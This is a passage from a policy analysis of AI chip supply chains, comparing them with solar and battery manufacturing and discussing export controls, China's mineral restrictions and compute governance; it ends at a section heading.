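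But the purchase is not large by Nvidia's standards. The 600,000 accelerators planned for all seven sites are about a tenth of the number Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, and the orders will probably spread over several years. A buyer of that size could reasonably ask for a better price, earlier delivery and a stock of spare parts kept in Europe, but it could not expect Washington to give up its right to stop the sales. Europe would have a better chance of winning that concession if it bargained with its own exports, since the American chip industry cannot expand without ASML's machines.

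## How well does the solar comparison fit AI chips?

The American solar record supports a general argument against paying for the last stages of an industry. It has four premises:

1. Companies that get subsidies or tariff protection build the stage nearest the customer first, because it is the cheapest and quickest to build.
2. They can meet the legal definition of a domestic product without moving the harder stages.
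3. The country then imports parts and machines instead of finished products.
4. One rival government has power over the companies that sell those parts and machines.

A country can make most of a product at home and still lose almost as much as before if a foreign government cuts off the remaining imports. Assembly can lead to further manufacturing, since China's own solar industry began that way. But Chinese firms could buy every machine they needed, and they owned the factories.

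### Where the comparison holds

Most countries that host AI data centres have started with the last stage of the supply chain, as the solar comparison assumes. The Gulf states, for example, began with data centres and import everything that goes into them. In the United States, however, TSMC opened a fab before any plant there could package its accelerators. The form of the subsidy probably helps explain this. The American chip credit covers a share of spending on plant and machines, so most of the money goes to fabs, which need the most of both. The solar credit pays for each watt produced, and for modules it covered the whole extra cost of producing in America. Governments therefore have some influence over which stage arrives first.

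Legal definitions of domestic production vary in how much they require. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an August order on grid equipment, defines an article as foreign-produced if it is not "manufactured, produced, or assembled" in the United States. Under a literal reading, a transformer assembled in Ohio from Chinese parts is not foreign-produced. The trade deal with Taiwan requires more, because it grants tariff-free imports in proportion to a company's American fab capacity, which a server assembler doesn't have. But a company can earn the allowance without packaging any chips in America.

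Making chips domestically shifts dependence to parts and machines at least as much as making solar panels domestically does. Akimitsu reports that five firms make about 90 per cent of the world's silicon wafers for chips and five firms sell about 70 per cent of the equipment for fabs. A new fab in Arizona or Hokkaido has to buy from the same few companies as older fabs in Taiwan.

### One rival or several allies

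Chip making is no less concentrated than solar manufacturing. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Akimitsu scores high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, advanced packaging at 8,100 and EUV lithography at the maximum of 10,000. Solar wafers score above 9,000 when concentration is measured by country. But nearly all solar wafer plants are under one government, while the hardest stages of chip making are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

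Spreading the stages over several countries gives little protection in itself, because a chip needs all of them. Suppose a single rival had a 5 per cent chance of cutting off supply in any year, while five allies each had a 1 per cent chance and decided independently. The chance that at least one ally did so would be

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049,$$

or almost the same. The protection comes from the allies' reasons not to. Taiwan needs Dutch machines and American design software, ASML needs customers in Taiwan and South Korea, and SK Hynix needs base chips from TSMC. A government that stopped its own exports would soon damage its own industry. China would also lose sales by stopping solar exports, but it would not lose any part of the supply chain that it needs to make panels.

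China has already used its power over some AI inputs. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply, as Akimitsu describes. But a buyer can stockpile gallium far more easily than a year's supply of solar wafers. The greater danger is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which could cut off chips even though Taiwan is a friendly supplier.

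For the United States, this makes domestic server assembly more useful than domestic panel assembly in one kind of crisis. If China stopped its exports but left Taiwan alone, American module plants would run out of cells and wafers, while a server plant in Texas would still receive accelerators. The server plant could run short of cheaper Chinese parts, but other countries make many of those. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the accelerators and leave the server plant idle too.

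The comparison with solar fits much better for a country that buys American chips, because Washington can stop the supply by itself. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes most governments outside the leading countries as "ordering takeout", since they provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and models. It advises governments to become the best in the world at some part of the supply chain if they can, so that other countries need them in return. ASML gives the Netherlands that position, but server assembly can't do the same for any country because it is too easy to move elsewhere.

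### Price and performance

A watt of solar power is the same whoever made the panel, so buyers choose largely on price. *Focusing Industrial Strategy* (Gordon, Allan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cost of a Chinese module at 11 cents per watt and an American one at 27.5 cents. A tariff can close that gap, at the buyer's expense.

Tariffs cannot close a performance gap between AI chips. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's, so a data centre using Huawei's chips would need about seven times as many to reach the same peak speed, along with more racks and network links. Even if each Huawei chip drew half as much power, the chips together would use about three and a half times as much electricity. A country where new power stations wait years for a grid connection could not easily supply the extra power.

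Server assembly is therefore less useful than panel assembly as a first step towards independence. A panel maker can buy cells from Laos one month and India the next, and later replace them with its own. But a company that starts by assembling Nvidia servers usually has to keep buying from Nvidia, because it would probably lose its customers if it switched to slower local chips. The exception is when the government keeps Nvidia out, as China has done.

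Competition on performance helps a country that reaches leading-edge chip fabrication. Chinese solar companies with spare capacity can sell wafers and panels below cost and put a new American plant out of business. TSMC's Arizona fabs do not face this threat, because nobody has the spare capacity to flood the market with leading-edge chips, and older chips are poor substitutes.

### Who can afford to produce at home

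A company can absorb the extra cost of producing in another country only if its margin is wide enough. If $m$ is the gross margin, the company's costs are $1-m$ of its price, and the largest increase in costs that leaves it with any gross profit at an unchanged price is

$$d = \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Gordon and colleagues put the average gross margin of Chinese solar manufacturers at 8.1 per cent between 2019 and 2024, which gives $d \approx 0.09$. A company with that margin could absorb a cost increase of 9 per cent, but American modules sold for 150 per cent more than Chinese ones. TSMC's gross margin of 67.7 per cent gives $d \approx 2.1$, so it would still make a gross profit if its costs tripled. Making chips in Arizona costs about 30 per cent more.

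The comparison is rough. Tariffs raise the price of American modules, so the price gap overstates the difference in costs. Gross profit also has to pay for TSMC's extensive research. But correcting for both would not close the gap between 9 and 210 per cent. A leading-edge fab can survive in an expensive country without permanent protection, but a solar factory there probably cannot.

Server assemblers earn lower margins than TSMC, but the extra cost of assembling servers domestically is small compared with the value of the chips inside. If assembly made up 3 per cent of a server's price and cost twice as much in Texas, the server would cost 3 per cent more. A buyer who urgently needs the chips would accept that. A country can therefore get domestic server assembly much more cheaply than domestic panel assembly, though it is no better protected if the chips stop arriving.

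High profits don't prevent supply dependence, as smartphones show. In *Does Manufacturing Matter?*, the chip industry historian Chris Miller points out that Apple makes margins of about 50 per cent on iPhones and earns about 80 per cent of the world's smartphone profits. China assembles most phones, but Chinese suppliers provide only about a quarter of an iPhone's parts by cost, and generally the less profitable ones. Apple still relies heavily on Chinese factories, which worries Miller much more for geopolitical than for economic reasons. A country that designs AI chips could likewise keep most of the profit and still be unable to make them.

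### How fast a cut-off hurts

A solar panel keeps producing for 25 to 30 years, according to Just Security. People disagree about how long an accelerator lasts, partly because that depends on what the owner wants to do with it.

In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that AI hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought that chips stay useful for training large models for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years after that. SiliconANGLE defends the six-year useful life that is becoming standard in company accounts, arguing that old chips move to less demanding work that still earns money. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, counters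 that strong demand for old chips would show up in rental prices, and that the available prices do not support the industry's case.

Epoch AI measured how long chip designs are used to train the largest AI models. It counted from each design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that were no longer used this way, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Many buyers get their chips a year or more after release, so an individual chip usually spends less time training the largest models than its design does.

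About 9 per cent of GPUs also fail each year, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary processors, according to the computer scientist David Bader in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025).

The table compares what a country would lose in two years without new equipment. Except in the row on breakdowns, it assumes the country bought the same amount every year, so its equipment is spread evenly over all ages.

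| Equipment | Life or failure rate | Share lost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years | about 7% |
| Accelerators, counting only breakdowns | 9% fail each year | about 17% |
| Accelerators, for any paid work | 6 years | about 33% |
| Accelerators, for training the largest models | 3.9 years | about 51% |

Real losses would be lower in both industries because most of the equipment is fairly new. If a country had doubled its purchases of accelerators every year, over two years it would lose about a fifth of its capacity for training the largest models, instead of half.

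Which row applies also depends on who has been cut off. An accelerator becomes obsolete because newer ones arrive. If a single country lost its supply, its rivals would keep buying new chips and that country's existing chips would fall behind, as in the bottom row. If a blockade stopped TSMC's shipments to everyone, few new chips would arrive anywhere, and chips would be lost mainly to breakdowns.

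This makes a plant that depends on imported accelerators less useful than one that depends on imported solar cells. Both would stop if imports were cut off. But the country with the solar plant would keep nearly all of its existing panels for years, while the country with the server plant would need a steady flow of chips just to maintain its computing capacity. Its engineers could repair broken servers and reuse working parts, which would slow the loss a little.

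### Inverters and remote control

Nobody can switch off a solar panel from abroad, because it contains no software. Inverters do contain software, and PV Tech's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (2026) notes that manufacturers can control their inverters remotely. Inverters also usually wear out before the panels do, so a solar farm can stay independent for 25 years only if its owner can replace them.

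In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added inverters made in any foreign country to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New equipment on the list cannot get FCC authorisation. Government agencies had concluded that foreign firms could turn the inverters off or use them to collect data. When the plan leaked, the Chinese embassy objected to "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026).

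Three weeks later a second notice from the FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to inverters that feed the grid and can take a wired or wireless communications component. It also stopped treating an inverter as foreign if it qualifies for the 45X tax credit, or if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 per cent of its component costs. If the parts cost 100 dollars, the manufacturer could spend 34 dollars on imports, which could easily include the communications board that makes remote control possible. An inverter made entirely in Germany would need special approval. The rule is meant to deal with remote control, but whether an inverter is exempt depends mostly on where the manufacturer spends its money.

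The White House order of 26 August addresses the risk more directly. It is based on who controls the supplier, and it covers software, maintenance and remote access as well as hardware. It also lets the energy secretary require installed equipment to be isolated, disconnected or replaced, after considering the effect on the power supply. But it bars nothing until the Energy Department has made a finding, and the department has until 24 December to publish its rules. President Trump issued a similar order in 2020, and PV Tech reports that officials never fully implemented it.

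AI services are easier to withdraw than inverters. The June order against Anthropic's models took effect immediately, and Just Security compares this kind of power with Elon Musk's ability to turn Starlink's satellite internet on and off over Ukraine. An accelerator that a customer owns is harder to cut off because it can run without a connection to its maker.

Domestic server assembly gives a government slightly more control than domestic panel assembly does. A government that oversees a server plant can inspect the circuit boards and choose the software that manages the servers, while a panel plant gives it no influence over inverters. But the AI chips' firmware still comes from the chip designer.

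### Batteries in Hungary

Solar might be unusual, so it helps to check the argument against another industry. Bartha examined 28 companies in Hungary's battery industry, most of them young and the largest owned by Korean or Chinese groups. Their combined revenue, after inflation, grew about 119-fold between 2016 and 2024. Cell factories brought in 88 per cent of it.

To see what Hungary kept, Bartha calculated each company's value added (wages, depreciation and operating profit) as a share of revenue. The median was 4.8 per cent for cell makers and about 17 per cent for makers of other components. As battery companies got past their start-up losses, the share rose, then levelled off at 15 to 18 per cent, about the level of Hungary's other export factories. The companies made a loss in 57 per cent of the years they were producing.

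The state's support was about 311,000 euros per job. EU rules barred Hungary from requiring local suppliers in return, but it could have required research jobs. A separate track of the same grant scheme required them, but the government did not use it for these plants.

Poland helps to show whether Hungary's grants were to blame. It supported battery plants mainly through tax exemptions, yet LG's cell plant near Wrocław also kept less of its revenue than the component makers did. The plant, which has made cells since 2018, kept 14 per cent in 2022 and has not kept a larger share since. Bartha concludes that the stage of production is a better predictor of the share a plant keeps than the country is. Only six Polish companies had usable accounts, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

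The study measures value rather than dependence, but the IEA projects a similar pattern in dependence, with Europe importing fewer Chinese cells and relying more on Chinese cathodes. Batteries therefore support the premise that dependence shifts to parts. Hungary also attracted cell fabrication, which is much harder than assembling battery packs, yet its companies still did not move into more valuable work. Evidence from American solar could not provide this warning, because the United States has mostly attracted module plants.

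TSMC's Arizona fabs resemble the Hungarian plants in that they belong to a foreign parent that develops its technology at home. Bartha cites research finding that wholly foreign-owned subsidiaries pass on less to local suppliers than joint ventures do. However, Arizona's chips are far more profitable than batteries. The Hungarian plants may also yet improve, since most had been producing for less than five years and CATL's had no revenue by 2024. Bartha judges improvement by whether a plant takes on more valuable work as it matures, a test that would suit Arizona too.

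## What does upstream concentration mean for export controls?

When a country relies on a concentrated supplier, the government with authority over that supplier can use an export control to cut the country off. The United States has done this to China's AI industry since October 2022, and China has done it to buyers of its minerals since 2023. The earlier formula for lost output, $L = (1-R)T - S$, also applies here, but the government imposing the control wants $L$ to be large, so it needs the rival to have few other sellers (a small $R$), a long replacement time ($T$) and small stocks ($S$).

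China could do little harm by withholding finished solar panels, because factories elsewhere could meet most of the demand, but it could do a great deal of harm by withholding wafers. A rival can weaken an export control by finding another seller, learning to make the product or stockpiling in advance. American controls on AI hardware have prompted all three responses.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

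Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, so a rule covering only goods exported from the United States would miss most of the trade. American law also covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods even with no American parts, if their maker used specified American technology or software, or made them in a plant whose main equipment was made using such technology.

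In an example from the Compute Law Blog, TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan with American design software for a Chinese customer. The sale needs an American licence even if the chip never enters the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now applies to sales of advanced AI chips anywhere in the world.

The foreign direct product rule works because upstream supply is concentrated. TSMC complies because it can't run a leading-edge fab without American machines and software, which the US government could withhold. When the United States extended the rule to Huawei's chips in 2020, TSMC stopped taking the company's orders. If a country without control over essential supplies passed the same law, foreign companies would ignore it.

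Even TSMC can't always tell who a customer is, as the Ascend dies it made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 show. Chip makers and packagers must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is an approved company or they can show that the chip isn't restricted. In November 2026 the United States reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that need a licence.

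### Finished chips

Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. It now reviews licence applications for some of these chips case by case, including Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply, arrange for a third party in the United States to test the chips, and check who will use them. Faster chips such as Blackwell don't qualify for case-by-case review.

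Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, with a combined peak speed more than a third that of the chips Huawei makes in an average quarter. Nvidia then stopped the shipments, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why or for how long.

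Finished chips are hard to control because they are small, valuable and numerous. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies might also have acquired Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the buyer is. A spokesperson said this had been the rule since 2023.

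Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will be passed on to others. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. In the solar trade cases, officials similarly added countries to a list as trade shifted to new routes. The chip rules, however, cover ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company gains no legal advantage by opening an office in Kuala Lumpur.

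### Memory

The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The ban covers the Korean suppliers through the foreign direct product rule. Only three companies make this memory in large quantities, so the ban should be much easier to enforce than a control on accelerators, which pass through many distributors and server makers.

The biggest weakness of the ban on high-bandwidth memory was that Chinese companies could stockpile it before the ban took effect. They bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for about 1.25 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each. At its 2025 rate, Huawei would need well over a year to make that many chips. The ban also applied only to memory sold by itself, not to stacks already packaged with a permitted processor. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that traders had used this gap by attaching stacks to cheap processors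 with weak solder, so that buyers in China could remove the stacks.

The ban on memory exports to China is having much more effect now that China's stocks are running out, because memory limits how many accelerators China can make more than logic dies do. Controlling one scarce component can limit the finished product better than controlling the product itself, because officials have only three memory sellers to watch.

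### Machines and servicing

The October 2022 rules restricted American sales of advanced chip-making machines to China and barred Americans from supporting its advanced fabs. A year later, BIS added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

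Under American rules alone, China could still have bought the most important machines, because ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld a licence since 2019. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. The Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and a year later for two older models. Washington was already restricting those two models by claiming authority over their American parts. When the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to chip-making machines in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

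The three governments did not impose their controls at the same time, which gave Chinese fabs time to buy foreign tools. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China surged in 2023 and early 2024, according to Goujon and colleagues. China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024.

Export controls on chipmaking machines leak less than controls on chips, because the machines are harder to smuggle. An EUV machine fills several cargo aircraft and needs ASML's engineers to keep working, and ASML knows where each one is. The leaks are mostly through older models, which a fab can push beyond their intended use with multiple patterning.

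Governments have restricted servicing least, although the foreign machines at SMIC and CXMT would wear out without it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use American jurisdiction abroad to make the Netherlands and Japan restrict spare parts and maintenance for controlled equipment in Chinese fabs. Its supporters wanted it in the annual defence bill, and The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill.

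### Renting chips abroad

For years a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could legally rent one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a view BIS confirmed in 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February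 2027 or face future export restrictions.

The rule measures computing in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold for a data centre is 12 million, or

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

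About 300 Blackwells would reach the same figure as the H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work as a single system count as one.

To rent the equivalent of 100,000 H100s without a licence, a Chinese company would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected sites. That would not work for training a large model, which needs the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running finished models, since each user's request can go to a different site. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than running models.

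*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can recommend videos or train a model, and a data centre's operator may not know which its customer is doing. Hidden ownership is another risk. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

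The rule will only work if many operators in many countries check their customers honestly, so it is much harder to enforce than a control on ASML or SK Hynix. But it could take effect quickly, because a company that rents chips has no stock to fall back on. Rented chips may also provide a large part of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

### Do controls slow China or build its industry?

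Supporters of export controls argue that the controls hold China back for years at a critical time. Critics reply that shutting out foreign suppliers gives Chinese companies a protected home market and a reason to replace every foreign input. Both effects are real, so the dispute is about which is larger and when.

The best evidence for supporters of export controls is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Goujon and colleagues count more than 11 times as much active capacity at TSMC for chips below 7 nanometres as at Huawei and SMIC for 7-nanometre chips. American AI companies spent about five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Some of the gap exists because American companies are richer, but China isn't short of electricity. By 2030 it could have 280 GW of spare power for data centres, more than twice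 as much as the United States. Even with Huawei's less efficient hardware, that would support as much computing as 110 GW of Nvidia systems, but China lacks the chips to use it.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion weights for each step of an answer, while a lack of computing power limited Chinese developers to tens of billions.

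Export controls have had a smaller effect on the quality of China's AI models. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by 3 to 14 months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The gap has stayed this small partly because of better algorithms, but also because of smuggled chips, rented chips and training on the output of American models. The effects of the new remote-access rule will show how much of China's progress depended on renting chips.

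The critics' best example is the storage-chip maker YMTC, which turned to Chinese toolmakers after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2022. By early 2026 it had 13 per cent of the world market for flash storage chips. The rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2024, while foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank, also supports the critics' argument.

Neither case shows what China would have done without the controls, and its drive for self-sufficiency long predates them. China made no memory chips of its own in 2015 and now has competitive producers. Its share of world production of older types of chip, for which Chinese companies could still buy most of the machines they needed, rose from about 17 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2023 and 40 per cent in 2025. Subsidies and a large home market evidently achieve a lot without any foreign ban. China's share grew faster after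 2023, perhaps because the controls pushed investment towards chips that Chinese fabs could still make.

Washington's January decision on the H200 was a small test of the critics' proposal to sell China more chips so that it has less reason to make its own. Beijing did not open its market in return. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. American controls may have convinced Beijing that it needed a protected market, but lifting them no longer ends that protection.

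A simple calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Suppose a rival would depend on a foreign input for $T_0$ more years without a control, and for only $T_1$ years with one. The rival's shortage is worth $b$ a year to the controlling government, after subtracting lost sales. Keeping the rival as a dependent customer would be worth $\ell$ a year. The control pays if

$$b\,T_1 > \ell\,(T_0 - T_1).$$

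If a control on machines cut the period of dependence from 15 years to 10, $b$ would have to be more than half of $\ell$. If a control on memory cut it from 9 years to 3, $b$ would have to be more than twice $\ell$. These invented periods show why a control is easier to justify on an input that takes long to replace. The formula also gives every year equal weight. Many supporters of controls expect AI to change the balance of military power within a decade, so for them the early years count far more than later ones.

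### What solar adds

Chinese companies learned to make polysilicon within a few years of being refused the technology, but they did not make their own solar manufacturing machines, which they could buy freely, until much later. This supports critics of export controls, since being refused a technology seems to have led companies to develop it sooner.

But the polysilicon makers had to replace only one process, not a machine with thousands of specialised suppliers. They also entered during a shortage. Controls on finished AI chips create a shortage too, and the higher prices that Huawei and Cambricon now charge help pay for the next factory.

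The solar record suggests that the worst policy would be to ban the finished product and keep selling the machines that make it. The rival's companies would then have high prices, captive customers and the equipment to serve them. The United States has restricted sales of both chips and chipmaking machines to China since 2022, but Chinese fabs still bought large amounts of equipment in 2023 and 2024, which brought the United States closer to this mistake than it intended. The solar technology controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 avoid this mistake because they would restrict factory know-how and leave panels on sale.

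### China's controls on minerals

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, after the first American chip controls. In December 2024, the day after Washington banned memory sales to China and restricted more chip-making machines, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Prices outside China rose sharply, but Washington made no visible concession for almost two years. Buyers needed small quantities, many had stocks, and some material still arrived through other countries. For example, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped after the ban.

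Restricting rare earths was far more effective. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China required licences to export seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets. Factories abroad ran short within weeks, and several stopped production. In May the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs, though the shortages were not the only pressure on Washington, because tariffs of more than 100 per cent were also hurting American importers. In early July, as part of a deal that also covered rare earths, Washington lifted a ban on selling chip design software to China that it had imposed only weeks before.

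The next round went even faster. In September 2025 the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its list. It also announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to trade products containing as little as 0.1 per cent by value of certain Chinese rare earths, even between two other countries. A 1,000-dollar motor would need a licence if it contained one dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium. Goujon and colleagues think China might find this impossible to enforce at scale, but that the threat of enforcing it selectively could be enough.

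The presidents met three weeks later, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year. They have since extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) for the Chinese rules and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) for the American one. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January.

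China has kept its other export controls in place. It still requires licences for the seven rare earths it listed in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also still bans sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Buyers responded by paying for other sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it $110 per kilogram for magnet metals, nearly twice the market price, for ten years. The guarantee lets the company sell at a profit however low Chinese prices go. The risk of being undercut by those prices has kept investors away from American solar wafers.

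Opening one mine outside China will not end dependence on Chinese supply. From 2020 to 2024 China accounted for about 90 per cent of the growth in world supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths. Its factories also buy more than half of the rare earths that go into magnets, so a new producer elsewhere has to find customers among the remaining buyers, who make up less than half of that market.

### Strong at some stages, exposed at others

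American and Chinese controls work at different speeds. Chinese chip makers denied new lithography machines fall behind over several years, while a car factory cut off from Chinese magnets can stop within a month. In a short dispute the faster control gives more leverage, even if the slower one would eventually do more damage. That probably explains why Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule so quickly, although it and its allies hold most of the chokepoints in chip making.

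Stocks are the cheapest defence against a fast control. A cut-off that ends in a bargain lasts much less time than it takes to build a mine. If it lasts $D$ months, the loss is roughly

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; (1-R)\,D - S\bigr).$$

A buyer with no other supplier and one month's stock would lose two months of output in a three-month supply cut, while one with six months' stock would lose none. In the rare-earth disputes of 2025, the United States made concessions after between three weeks and three months, so six months' stock might have removed most of China's leverage. Even a larger stock would run out in a lasting ban, since a new mine takes about eight years to develop.

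A government that plans to tighten its own controls should therefore fill those stocks first. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, Goujon and colleagues expect China could retaliate by restricting magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which go into chip-making machines. ASML has prepared for a magnet shortage, but its smaller suppliers may not have. The bill could then interrupt production of new machines for TSMC and Intel while SMIC's existing machines kept running.

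China might retaliate against the Netherlands or Japan instead of the United States. Their companies would lose the servicing revenue, and their car makers need Chinese magnets too. Washington could force ASML and Tokyo Electron to comply because their machines contain American parts, but that would give them a reason to design those parts out. An agreement to share stockpiles and the burden of lost sales would cost more at first but be more likely to last. Goujon and colleagues similarly argue for a coalition that pools its demand for minerals and responds jointly when China restricts them.

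## What does upstream concentration mean for compute governance?

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of where it is, to regulate how people develop and use AI, including companies in the regulator's own country. It is broader than export controls, which restrict who may buy AI chips. Both depend on the same chokepoints, so a country that builds its own chips becomes harder to cut off and to regulate from outside.

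### Four properties of computing hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm, and a government can do little to get it back. Compute comes from physical machines, and Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate it because large amounts of it are detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by very few firms.

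Large-scale compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the supply chain for nuclear technology. Each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip have only one.

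Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training uses about 30 per cent of that. A run at the threshold would therefore need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3 \times 990 \times 10^{12} \times 3600} \approx 94 \text{ million chip-hours,}$$

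or 13,000 H100s running for 300 days. Only a large company could afford that, so a rule of this kind leaves nearly everyone alone. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Governments could use these properties to find out who can train powerful models, to direct chips towards projects they favour, and to withhold chips from developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues present many of their proposals as ideas to investigate, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

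### What later work has changed

Supplier concentration has held up best, since nobody has displaced ASML or TSMC. The other three properties look weaker than they did in 2024.

Detecting a training run depends on the developer training the model in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many, so this kind of distributed training is still far from the frontier. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The paper warns that training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

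Counting training operations also misses the computing that a model uses when it answers questions, known as inference. Many recent models give better answers if they spend longer on each one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests judging a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of both amounts,

$$S = w_T \ln C_T + w_I \ln C_I ,$$

where $C_T$ is training compute and $C_I$ is inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would score the same if it used ten times as much for its answers. A regulator could find out $C_T$ before the model's release, but $C_I$ depends on what customers do with it later.

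Smuggling and renting have shown that controlling who can use chips is harder than physically securing them. Restricting access to chips also does little once a model's weights are public. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no shared network operator can monitor someone running a downloaded model at home. It leaves such cases to hardware rules, which can't reach models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

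The American reporting order ended in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access counts computing power again, but only to restrict Chinese customers.

### How a location check works

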